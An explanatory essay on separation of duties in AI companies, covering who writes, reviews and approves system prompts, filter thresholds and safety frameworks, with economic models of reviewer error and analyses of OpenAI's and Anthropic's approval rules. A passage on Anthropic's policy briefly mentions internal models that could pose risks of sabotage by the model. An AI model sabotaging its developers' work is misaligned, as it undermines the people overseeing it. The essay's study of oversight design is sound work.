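# Separation of duties in AI deployment: who writes, reviews and approves safety policies, and what the records show

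## What separation of duties means and which AI policies it covers

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no person or team can complete it, or hide an error in it, alone. For example, the employee who approves an invoice cannot also send the payment. Companies that develop AI must choose whether to divide work on their safety policies in the same way. These policies are the written or machine-readable rules that limit what an AI system may do or when anyone may train, release or change it. Someone has to write each rule, judge whether it is good enough and put it into force, and in a small team with a launch date, one person can easily do all three.

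### One instruction, from draft to live service

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in April 2026, gives a well-documented example. Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs on Claude models. Its system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. A few weeks before releasing a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic staff began tuning the product for it. The model was wordy, so they added an instruction that began "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is an action such as opening a file or running a test). The instruction also capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more.

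Staff tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations they ran, and shipped it with the model on April 16. Users had been complaining since March that Claude Code was getting worse, and the complaints had several causes. While investigating, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

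In principle, different people could have stopped that instruction at different points. While it was a draft, only its author could. The people running the evaluations could have reported a failure during testing, but their tests did not measure the problem. A colleague reading the change could have objected to a hard word limit. Whoever had the authority to approve the prompt could have refused, and the engineer who deployed it could have declined to do so without an approval. After April 16, users could still complain, and staff with the authority could still roll the change back. Anthropic does not give names or job titles for any of these steps, so an outsider cannot tell whether five people held those powers or one did.

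The harm here was to code quality, not to anyone's safety. But an instruction about how to answer a suicidal user, or a stranger asking about nerve agents, can be stored in the same kind of file and released through the same process. The remedies Anthropic announced are mostly tests: a broad suite of evaluations on every prompt change to Claude Code, plus a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable. The company also built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, but it does not say whether a second person must approve each change.

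### The definition and its origins

The usual reference for the term is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published the current revision in 2020 and issued a minor update in August 2025. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separating, and to set access rights on its systems to match. The access rights matter because a written rule against authors deploying their own prompts does little if every author's account can deploy them.

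NIST lets each organisation decide which duties to separate, so a company could formally comply without separating any that matter. NIST does advise that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. It also advises organisations to consider all their systems together, because violations can span several of them. For instance, an engineer working on an AI product might lack permission to edit the prompt file but still be able to alter the service that loads it.

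The stated purpose of AC-5 is to guard against people who abuse their privileges and to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". Two people who collude can still defeat the control. Its purpose also does not quite fit the Claude Code case, where nobody meant any harm.

Bookkeepers had long separated the person who held the cash from the person who kept the ledger, so that a theft would show up as a mismatch unless both took part. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* applied a similar idea to computing under the name "separation of privilege", crediting the observation to Roger Needham in 1973. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold them. No single accident, deception or betrayal by one keyholder is then enough to open the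 lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. It presents the principle as a warning sign for designers, not an absolute rule.

In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned the bookkeeping practice of separating duties into a rule of commercial computer security. They argued that military policy was mostly about who may read secrets, whereas businesses care more about who may alter records. In a purchase, for example, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment. An employee who can do all four can pay an invented supplier for goods that never came. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule was that anyone who may create or certify a procedure for changing data may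 not also run it on live data, so that altering the set of approved procedures takes at least two people. The rule carries over fairly easily to an AI company if "system prompt" replaces "procedure". In October 1987, specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to respond to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

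Dual control is narrower than separation of duties, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It requires two authorised people to act together to complete a single step. NIST lists it separately, as dual authorisation or two-person control. It suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when an emergency needs an immediate response. The four-eyes principle is looser. A second person checks the work, perhaps only by reading it, and the system need not block the work until that person approves it. Least privilege limits each person or program to the access its task requires, however many others are involved.

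A company can have some of these without the rest. Two engineers who approve each other's prompt edits satisfy the four-eyes principle, but their team can still make any change without asking anyone outside it. This arrangement protects against one person's carelessness, but much less against a whole team that is eager to ship.

### The layers of AI safety policy

Rules about an AI system's conduct exist at several levels, which differ greatly in how quickly the rules change and how many people a change can affect.

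The broadest policy is the safety framework, which sets out how a company handles severe risks such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon commit to revisiting their frameworks at least once a year, and Microsoft commits to discussing improvements every six months. Meta and xAI expect to publish updates but don't say how often. A change to a framework can affect every later model, and so anyone who uses one or could be harmed by one.

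A decision to train or release a model applies the framework to a single case. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the stages at which safeguards may be needed: further training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, large-scale release through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model), extension with tools or internet access, and irreversible release such as open-sourcing. These decisions can come every couple of months. For example, Anthropic put Opus 4.6 into Claude Code in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. The government advised starting with small or reversible deployments, which leaves time to notice harm. A company cannot recall a model after open-sourcing it, so any review has to happen before release.

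A behaviour specification is a document about how a model should act, such as when to refuse, whose instructions to follow and how to handle contested subjects. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution are the best-known examples. OpenAI has issued several dated versions of the Model Spec since the first in May 2024. Developers use these documents in training, so a new clause mostly reaches the public with a new model, including people who use that model through other companies' products. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model, and customers who break it can lose access. When the company rewrites the policy, the new terms apply to all customers at once.

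System prompts change more often. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, and the company updates it periodically. These updates do not apply to the API. Anthropic lists several dated versions for some models, so the prompt can change while the model stays the same. For current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, so outsiders see only part of what is in use.

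Filter thresholds are easier still to change. The UK government noted that a deployed system typically combines the main model with smaller components, including moderation filters. A filter might score each message by how likely it is to be a request for help with a weapon, and software then blocks every message that scores above a set number. If an engineer raises that number from 0.80 to 0.90 in the configuration, messages that score between the two get through for every user behind the filter, possibly within minutes. The engineer may well think of this as tuning rather than a change in policy.

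A board can read a framework revision once a year but not every prompt edit, so at the faster levels the reviewer is more likely to be a colleague or an automated test. The levels also depend on one another, in a way that Saltzer and Schroeder described for computer files. To learn whether a user, O'Hara, can get at a file, one must check whether he has access today, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. Similarly, an engineer who can edit the rule about who approves filter changes can in effect loosen a filter alone, even if the rule currently requires someone else's approval.

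### Authors, reviewers, approvers, implementers and auditors

The author drafts a policy or a change to one. The reviewer examines it and gives an opinion, and the approver decides whether it takes effect. The implementer then makes the change in the live system, and the auditor later checks whether everyone followed the rules. A person or a team may fill any of these roles, and software now does some of the reviewing.

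A safety team that can write a critical memo but cannot delay a launch is a reviewer, not an approver. The value of its review depends partly on how independent its judgement, information, pay and reporting line are of the policy's author. A reviewer from another department who sees only the author's own summary of the tests is only partly independent, because the reviewer still relies on the author for information, though not for pay.

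Official guidance is less specific about these roles. In 2023 the UK government suggested optional internal checks for companies, including "thoughtful separation of roles within risk management", board sign-off for the policy on scaling up models, and named individuals accountable for key decisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance is close to the auditor's job. The other three cover ongoing risk management, and a company could assign all of them without deciding who approves a given prompt edit.

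Auditors work from the review record, which shows who proposed, reviewed and approved a change, when, on what evidence and despite what objections. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that records could replace prevention, because a clever attacker who gets into a computer can also erase the evidence of tampering. This is a good reason not to let people control the record of their own actions.

### Overrides, bypasses and unsafe approvals

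An override occurs when someone with the authority to do so decides to proceed with a change despite a reviewer's objection. A bypass occurs when a change goes into force without the required review. Users may not notice the difference, but a properly kept record will show the objection and who overruled it for an override, and no review for a bypass. A related NIST provision allows designated roles to override automated access controls under conditions the organisation has defined, such as a threat to human life, and requires the system to audit the override. An emergency change goes into force before review on condition that someone reviews it afterwards. If nobody does, the change was a bypass.

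Changes go unreviewed when someone bypasses a required review, as xAI reported of its Grok chatbot's prompt in 2025, or when the company never required one. The unreviewed-change rate covers both cases. It is the share of changes in force that no one but their author had approved beforehand. A code repository that blocks any change without a second person's approval can lower this rate.

A company could get that rate to zero and still ship unsafe changes, because reviewers miss things. Anthropic's reviewers missed a bug that same spring, though it again affected quality rather than safety. On March 26 the company released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. The bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The code had passed multiple human and automated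 reviews, several kinds of testing and the staff's own use of the product, so nothing would have looked wrong in a log of approvals. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When the company later ran its automated reviewer on the same code with access to the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

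## Theory: when a second reviewer helps and when it does not

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes independently of the first, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Of 1,000 faulty changes to a system prompt, 200 would get past one reviewer but only 40 would get past two.

This basic argument for a second reviewer assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a fault makes the other neither more nor less likely to miss it. It also assumes that both reviewers work as hard as they would alone, know enough to judge the change, have the power to stop it and are willing to use that power. Economists have modelled what happens when these assumptions fail. Their examples are mostly firms, factories and regulators, so they apply to AI companies only by analogy. The probabilities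 below are illustrative, not measured.

### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers may have the same training and rely on the same tests. Suppose that 15% of faults are invisible to both of them, perhaps because no test covers that kind of fault. Each reviewer still misses 20% of faults overall, so the invisible faults account for 15 of those 20 percentage points. The other 5 points come from the 85% of faults that a reviewer could have seen. On a visible fault, then, each reviewer's miss rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.059. If their slips on visible faults are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is

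0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.15 + 0.003 = 0.153.

The second reviewer now cuts the number of escaped faults from 200 to 153, not to 40. Each reviewer still catches 80% of faults, so a manager could not discover this from either reviewer's record alone and would have to compare which faults each one missed.

Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot barely helps, because 15% of the faults get through however many reviewers the company pays. A third such reviewer leaves about 150 faults, whereas a third independent reviewer would leave 8. Sah and Stiglitz's *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) states that enough decision makers, suitably arranged, can reach perfect decisions however fallible each one is, provided their judgements are better than random. It treats cost as the only obstacle, but a shared blind spot is another.

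Whether a reviewer's mistakes are independent can therefore matter more than the reviewer's skill. An outsider who misses three-quarters of all faults, but whose mistakes are independent, would bring the joint miss rate down to 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, slightly lower than with the skilled colleague who has the shared blind spot. The joint rate can be even lower than independence would predict if each reviewer is strong where the other is weak. For example, if one knows biology and the other knows how people in distress write to chatbots, they may miss few of the same faults.

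### Reviewers who rely on each other

A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check may look less carefully. If both relax until each misses 45% of faults, together they miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. The company then pays two reviewers to catch as many faults as one careful reviewer would. With the 15% blind spot as well, the pair would miss about 26%, more than a single careful reviewer.

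It can be reasonable for a reviewer to put in less effort when a colleague will check the same work. Suppose an extra hour of reading would let a reviewer catch 10 more faults in every 100. If there is no other reviewer, that hour stops 10 more faults from getting through. With a colleague who independently catches 80% of faults, it stops only 2 more, because the colleague would have caught the other 8 anyway.

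*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) is the classic treatment of shared effort. Moral hazard is the temptation to slack when others bear part of the consequences. In the basic setting, which Border (2004) works through in notes of the same title, members can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort, and each cares only about money and effort. An efficient member would keep working until the effort of another hour outweighed what it added to the output. But someone who receives half of the output stops when that effort outweighs half of what the hour adds. For both members of a pair to work efficiently, each would have to keep 100% of any extra output, and the shares cannot add up to 200%. For reviewers, the output is the harm they prevent, and they personally gain very little from preventing it.

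Holmström's remedy is an outsider who can reward or punish the whole group. For instance, the outsider pays everyone a bonus if the result meets a target and nobody if it does not, so any one member's slacking puts that member's whole bonus at risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, pointed out that such contracts do not generally produce efficient effort when members dislike risk, as most reviewers presumably do. In the opening example, two careful reviewers still miss 4% of faults, and they would resent losing a bonus over one of those.

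A company can also make individual effort easier to see. The 1981 working-paper version of Holmström's article analyzes when monitoring is worth having and concludes that comparing team members is useful only for the information it provides. Recording each person's verdict separately, before either sees the other's, would give a manager some of that information.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers several bosses who share the return from a project and each decide how hard to investigate it. Each has less incentive to investigate than a sole boss would, because each gets only a share of the benefit and another boss may find out the facts anyway. Suppose that each further unit of checking is harder, in proportion to the checking already done, and that the author's behaviour stays the same. If a sole boss would learn the facts 80% of the time, the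 paper's formula implies that each of two bosses with equal shares would do so only 29% of the time. The chance that at least one of them learns the facts would be 49%. If each instead had the full return at stake, that chance would be 69%, still below 80%.

The result depends on how much effort reviewing takes. If a quick look takes no effort and a deeper one is practically impossible, reviewers can't do less when others are added, so every extra reviewer helps. Automated tests are close to this case, since a script runs the same checks regardless of who else is reviewing. But people who must read a long change and imagine how it could go wrong can do less when someone else is also reviewing.

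### One approval or two

Besides letting faults through, reviewers also reject good changes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; article version in the *American Economic Review*, 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of combining fallible judgements. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and one approval is enough.

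Suppose two reviewers each independently approve a good change with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. A hierarchy approves a change only if both reviewers do, so it approves 0.9² = 81% of good changes and 0.2² = 4% of bad ones. A polyarchy rejects a change only if both reviewers do, so it approves 1 − 0.1² = 99% of good changes and 1 − 0.8² = 36% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good changes rejected | Bad changes approved |
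|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 19% | 4% |
| Either of two is enough | 1% | 36% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 10.4% |

The last row is a simple committee, a form that Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analysed in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*. In this example it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, but a third person has to be available.

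Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends on how many proposals are bad and how much harm they do. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 proposed changes are good. Requiring a second approval then stops 8 more bad changes, but also about 86 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if the average bad change does more than about 11 times as much harm as the average good change does good. Loosening a filter for questions about nerve agents could easily be that harmful, but rewording a greeting would not be. This is a reason to require a second approval only for some kinds of change, with someone other than the author deciding which kind each change is.

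These numbers are based on reviewers keeping the same standards under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz showed that sensible reviewers would change their standards. In their model, reviewers in a hierarchy are laxer because someone else will recheck what they approve or has already checked what they receive. When standards can adjust, a hierarchy does not necessarily stop more bad projects than a polyarchy. In one of their examples, the polyarchy performs better when most proposals are bad. A company that adds a required approval and expects bad approvals to fall from 20% to 4% is therefore assuming that its first reviewer will not become more lenient.

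The drawback of a second approval is clearest when a safety fix is urgent. If a deployed model has begun to give dangerous medical advice and an engineer has written a prompt change that stops it, rejecting the change leaves the danger in place. Requiring two approvals nearly doubles the chance of a wrongful rejection, from 10% to 19%. Users also remain exposed while the engineer looks for the second approver, a delay the table leaves out.

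One option is to let either of two people tighten a rule but require both to loosen it. However, this would also let through 36% of bad fixes, which matters because a stricter rule is not always safer. For example, a hastily widened filter might block a suicidal user from reaching a helpline. Letting either person tighten a rule alone is safest when staff can quickly undo the change.

Sah and Stiglitz noted that requiring both people to approve a change is logically the same as giving each a veto. But the two rules differ when someone doesn't respond. A veto only works if the objector tells the others, so the change goes ahead if the objection gets lost or the objector is on holiday. When both people must approve, the change can't go ahead until each has said yes.

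### The approver who knows less than the author

The person with the right to approve a change often knows much less about it than its author. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their main model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss learns the facts, she chooses her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because on average it is better than doing nothing and she might pick something worse herself.

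Suppose that the head of a safety team investigates 30% of prompt changes herself, and the author has a well-researched proposal 90% of the time. The author then has real authority over 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of the decisions, although the safety head signs all of them. In the model, she investigates only some changes because checking takes time that she could spend elsewhere.

The model also gives a rule for how much the approver checks. She keeps investigating until the effort of a little more equals its benefit, (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of her preferred outcome, e is the chance that the author is well informed, and α is the share of B that she can expect from the author's preferred outcome. If e is 0.9, this benefit is only 19% of B when their aims nearly coincide (α = 0.9), but 55% when α is 0.5. It makes sense to check trusted authors less, but an approver who overestimates how far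 an author shares her aims will check too little.

An author gains more real authority when the approver supervises many authors, and so has less time for each, or when a deadline is near. Aghion and Tirole found that the more urgent the decision, the more likely the boss is to approve without learning the facts. They suggested, without modelling it fully, that an author whose aims differ from the boss's may gain by submitting a proposal late, and that a boss might do well to examine late proposals more closely. An approver who receives a prompt change on the eve of a launch could do the same.

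The power to overrule can also leave the approver less informed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ widely from his boss's does better to keep quiet about what he knows, because a well-informed boss is more likely to reject the option he prefers. Formal authority can also discourage policy authors from investigating at all, since someone else may overturn the result. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Their argument for less checking therefore applies better to finding useful new instructions than to enforcing a known ban on weapons advice.

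In the main model, rubber-stamping makes sense partly because the author's preferred project never hurts the boss on average. That assumption is doubtful for safety policy, where a bad change may be worse than no change. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where some project would do harm. If the author can supply evidence that the boss can verify, an uninformed boss can withhold approval until the author has ruled that project out. The safety head can therefore know less than the author, but she needs the power to refuse and the habit of refusing when the evidence is missing.

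Emergency changes resemble what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the boss can reverse a subordinate's decision afterwards but does so only when leaving it in place would do more harm than reversing it. This arrangement suits a prompt edit that an engineer can roll back in minutes, but not the open-sourcing of a model.

### Reviewers who side with the author

A reviewer may see a fault and still not report it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal version 1986) studies a chain of three people. A worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample, and a principal, who sees neither the worker's effort nor the parts' quality, relies on the engineer's report. If the principal can see all payments between them, honest reporting is cheap to arrange. The engineer has no reason to lie because their wage is fixed, and the worker's pay can depend on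 the report.

Hidden favours undo this arrangement. Suppose a prompt author gets a $10,000 bonus if the review is clean. A reviewer on a fixed salary loses nothing by overlooking a fault, so almost any favour in return leaves both of them better off. Paying the reviewer according to the report does not help, because the two can agree on whichever report brings in the most money and split the money. In Tirole's extreme case, the report becomes worthless and the principal would do better not to hire a reviewer.

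Tirole thought that most of these favours did not involve money. Foremen who covered for their workers had a calmer workshop, and defence contractors gave jobs to officials they had dealt with. He admitted that much of this evidence was casual. At an AI company, the favour could be as small as quick approval of the reviewer's next change. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added a version in which the reviewer accepts a favour and stops looking, and so can later say truthfully that they saw nothing wrong.

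Tirole argued that collusion is easier in long relationships, because people can return favours over time. Companies can make review more independent by rotating reviewers or bringing in outsiders, but outsiders often see less of what goes on inside the company. If the quality of the work eventually becomes visible, they can instead tie the reviewer's reward to the outcome, so that the reviewer loses by covering for the author. This would work better for a faulty filter that causes complaints within days than for a rare disaster that might not happen for years, if at all.

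Another approach is to split the supervision. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who may put their own interests before the public's, and shows that dividing tasks and monitoring among several regulators can limit each one's scope for collusion. The result depends on the kind of secret deal the regulators can offer, and holds when the regulated firm would accept the deal whatever its own characteristics. In an AI company, one reviewer might run the evaluations while another reads user complaints, with each reporting to a different manager, so that a policy's author would have to win over both reviewers.

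Dividing oversight also has drawbacks. In a related model, Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two regulators reduced the profit the firm made from its private information, but also made the allocation of resources less efficient. In practice, if each reviewer sees only part of a system, both may miss a fault that arises from how the parts interact. The Claude Code bug that reviewers missed may have been of this kind, since an automated reviewer later found it when given access to related repositories.

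Reviewers with different aims may still be worth having. Aghion and Tirole suggested that disagreement between bosses can give each a stronger reason to get informed rather than rely on the other's recommendation. It can also lead to more vetoes, and where decisions are collegial, an author may be able to play one boss off against the other.

### Claims that the evidence can test

If these models apply even roughly to AI companies, a reviewer with independent information should catch more faults than one who reads only the author's summary. Reviewers with different blind spots should together catch more than equally skilled colleagues who share tests and training. A less skilled outsider might even add more to a review than a highly skilled colleague.

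A second reviewer is likely to change more decisions when they have enough authority, time and evidence to refuse a change. If the reviewer can only comment, or has to sign dozens of changes before a launch, the author's proposals will probably go through almost unchanged. People are also likely to miss more problems when they know someone else will check, unless they personally face consequences for careless approval. Researchers can test that claim in laboratory experiments, and could use company records to check whether pairs who have worked together for years approve more of each other's changes.

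## What AI companies' published rules say about who decides

Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive makes the final decision on releasing a model that could cause severe harm. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a safety officer approve the company's risk assessments together, and in one situation the board and an independent trust must approve them too. Both companies have other people examine the evidence first. The rules differ mainly in how easily the decision-makers can go against those people's advice.

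Who may change a safety framework matters as well as who approves releases under it, because anyone who can change the release test without anyone else's approval can loosen it before the next launch. Other developers may divide these powers differently from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How OpenAI approves a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that might contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The latest published version appears to be the second, dated April 15, 2025. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework.

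OpenAI rates a model's ability as "High" if it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. When automated tests suggest that a new model has reached this threshold, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

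If the model has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

The recommendation goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can decide without the Safety Advisory Group taking part, because the group has no power to "filibuster".

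The Safety Advisory Group therefore reviews releases but does not approve them. It has more authority before a release, when it approves the threat models, which describe how a particular harm could come about, and decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework. If a chief executive wanted to release a model against the group's advice, the group's analysis would already be on file.

The group is not very independent of the person it advises. Leadership appoints the members and the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for one year and leadership may reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid causing trouble, even if leadership would never hold an objection against them. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. The group may seek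 independent expert opinions but isn't required to.

OpenAI's board sits above its leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. These powers are a real check, but OpenAI does not require the committee's consent before a release or set a deadline for telling it about one. After a release, the board can limit harm by withdrawing a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights (the numerical parameters that let others run it themselves) are already public.

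OpenAI says it will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but it does not specifically promise to tell the public when leadership has overruled the group.

For models with High capability, OpenAI calls in the same document for "separation of duties" in access to its systems, and says that several people should approve and review changes to critical infrastructure. This rule for engineers is stricter than the one for releasing a model, which the chief executive can approve alone.

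### Who can change OpenAI's rules

Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same process as releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The person who decides whether a model meets the framework's requirements can therefore also change those requirements, unless the board reverses the change. The framework does not specify who may propose a change.

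On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployments.

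Section 7.1 sets out a different procedure for amending the document itself. Proposals may come from the Safety Advisory Group, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer, the Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are needed. Material updates go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU code of practice. OpenAI must publish material changes and its justification for them within 30 days of the update.

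The section headed "Update and approval process" does not name an approver. "For oversight" could mean that the boards receive a draft they can reject, or a notice of a change already in force. The Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse leadership's decisions, and this power may extend to the newer framework, but OpenAI does not say so. A clear veto would need a sentence such as "no material update takes effect until the committee has approved it".

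It is also unclear who decides which updates are material. Suppose someone proposes new wording for the level at which a model counts as dangerous in cyberattacks. If the legal department considers it a clarification, the boards may never receive it. But the change is material in practice if it lets through a model that the old wording would have stopped.

Attaching powers to job titles also has a weakness, because a company can then redistribute those powers by reorganising its staff, without amending any rule. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. TNW also reported that Dylan Scandinaro,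 who had run preparedness, had moved to narrower work. It is unclear whether anyone is still Head of Preparedness. The other people on the list can still propose updates, so the immediate effect is probably small.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. It had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level of danger, for cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised in the 2025 version to update the framework before any model reached that level. It does not say in the August announcement who will write or approve the revision. Under the existing procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would review it and the chief executive would decide.

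### How Anthropic approves its risk assessments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Much of it concerns Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of Anthropic's models and the safeguards in place, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks.

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outside experts to comment too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. They promptly send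 their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

Sending the internal comments with the approved report is useful. A director who received only the report would know what the chief executive and the officer concluded, but might not learn that a specialist had objected to one of the tests.

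If either the chief executive or the officer can block a report, their joint approval works like the two-person hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's model. That hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects as long as the two people judge independently and neither lowers their standards. But Anthropic does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who appoints the officer and can remove them. If the chief executive could dismiss the officer, the officer would find it harder to refuse, so requiring the officer's approval would add less protection than it seems to.

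Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The policy does not make clear whether the chief executive must also approve these decisions, or whether the separate analysis must go through the same rounds of comment as a full report.

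Anthropic can publish later still when it uses a model only internally. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model. In its next Risk Report, it must also discuss how it made such decisions between reports and whether they still look reasonable. Outsiders may learn the reasons for a decision only after staff have been using the model for weeks.

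Changing the policy takes more people than approving a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. The chief executive cannot loosen the rules without the board's approval, whereas OpenAI's board would have to step in to stop such a change. A director who wants a stricter policy apparently has to persuade the chief executive and the officer to propose it. The Trust has a right to give its opinion on a change but cannot block it.

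### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The first version of the policy already committed Anthropic to appointing such an officer, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Under the current policy, the officer proposes updates when needed, interprets the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The officer also oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources, and receives and addresses reports of violations.

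These duties combine most of the roles that separation of duties is supposed to keep apart. The officer can help write a rule, interpret it, approve a release under that interpretation, and then receive a complaint that the release broke the rule. Interpretation matters a great deal because many of the policy's key terms call for judgement. For example, the company must publish an extra analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, and people could reasonably disagree about when a model meets that standard.

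There are good reasons to combine some of these duties. The person who drafted a rule usually knows its purpose, and staff with an urgent question need to know whom to ask. An officer who sees the contracts, the resources and the release decisions may also notice conflicts that separate officials would miss. The officer does not act entirely alone, since the board approves the policy's text and the chief executive also approves the Risk Reports.

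Complaints are the weakest point, because the officer may have approved the decision that an employee is complaining about. To guard against this, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, one of them an executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient will be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to anyone who makes a report.

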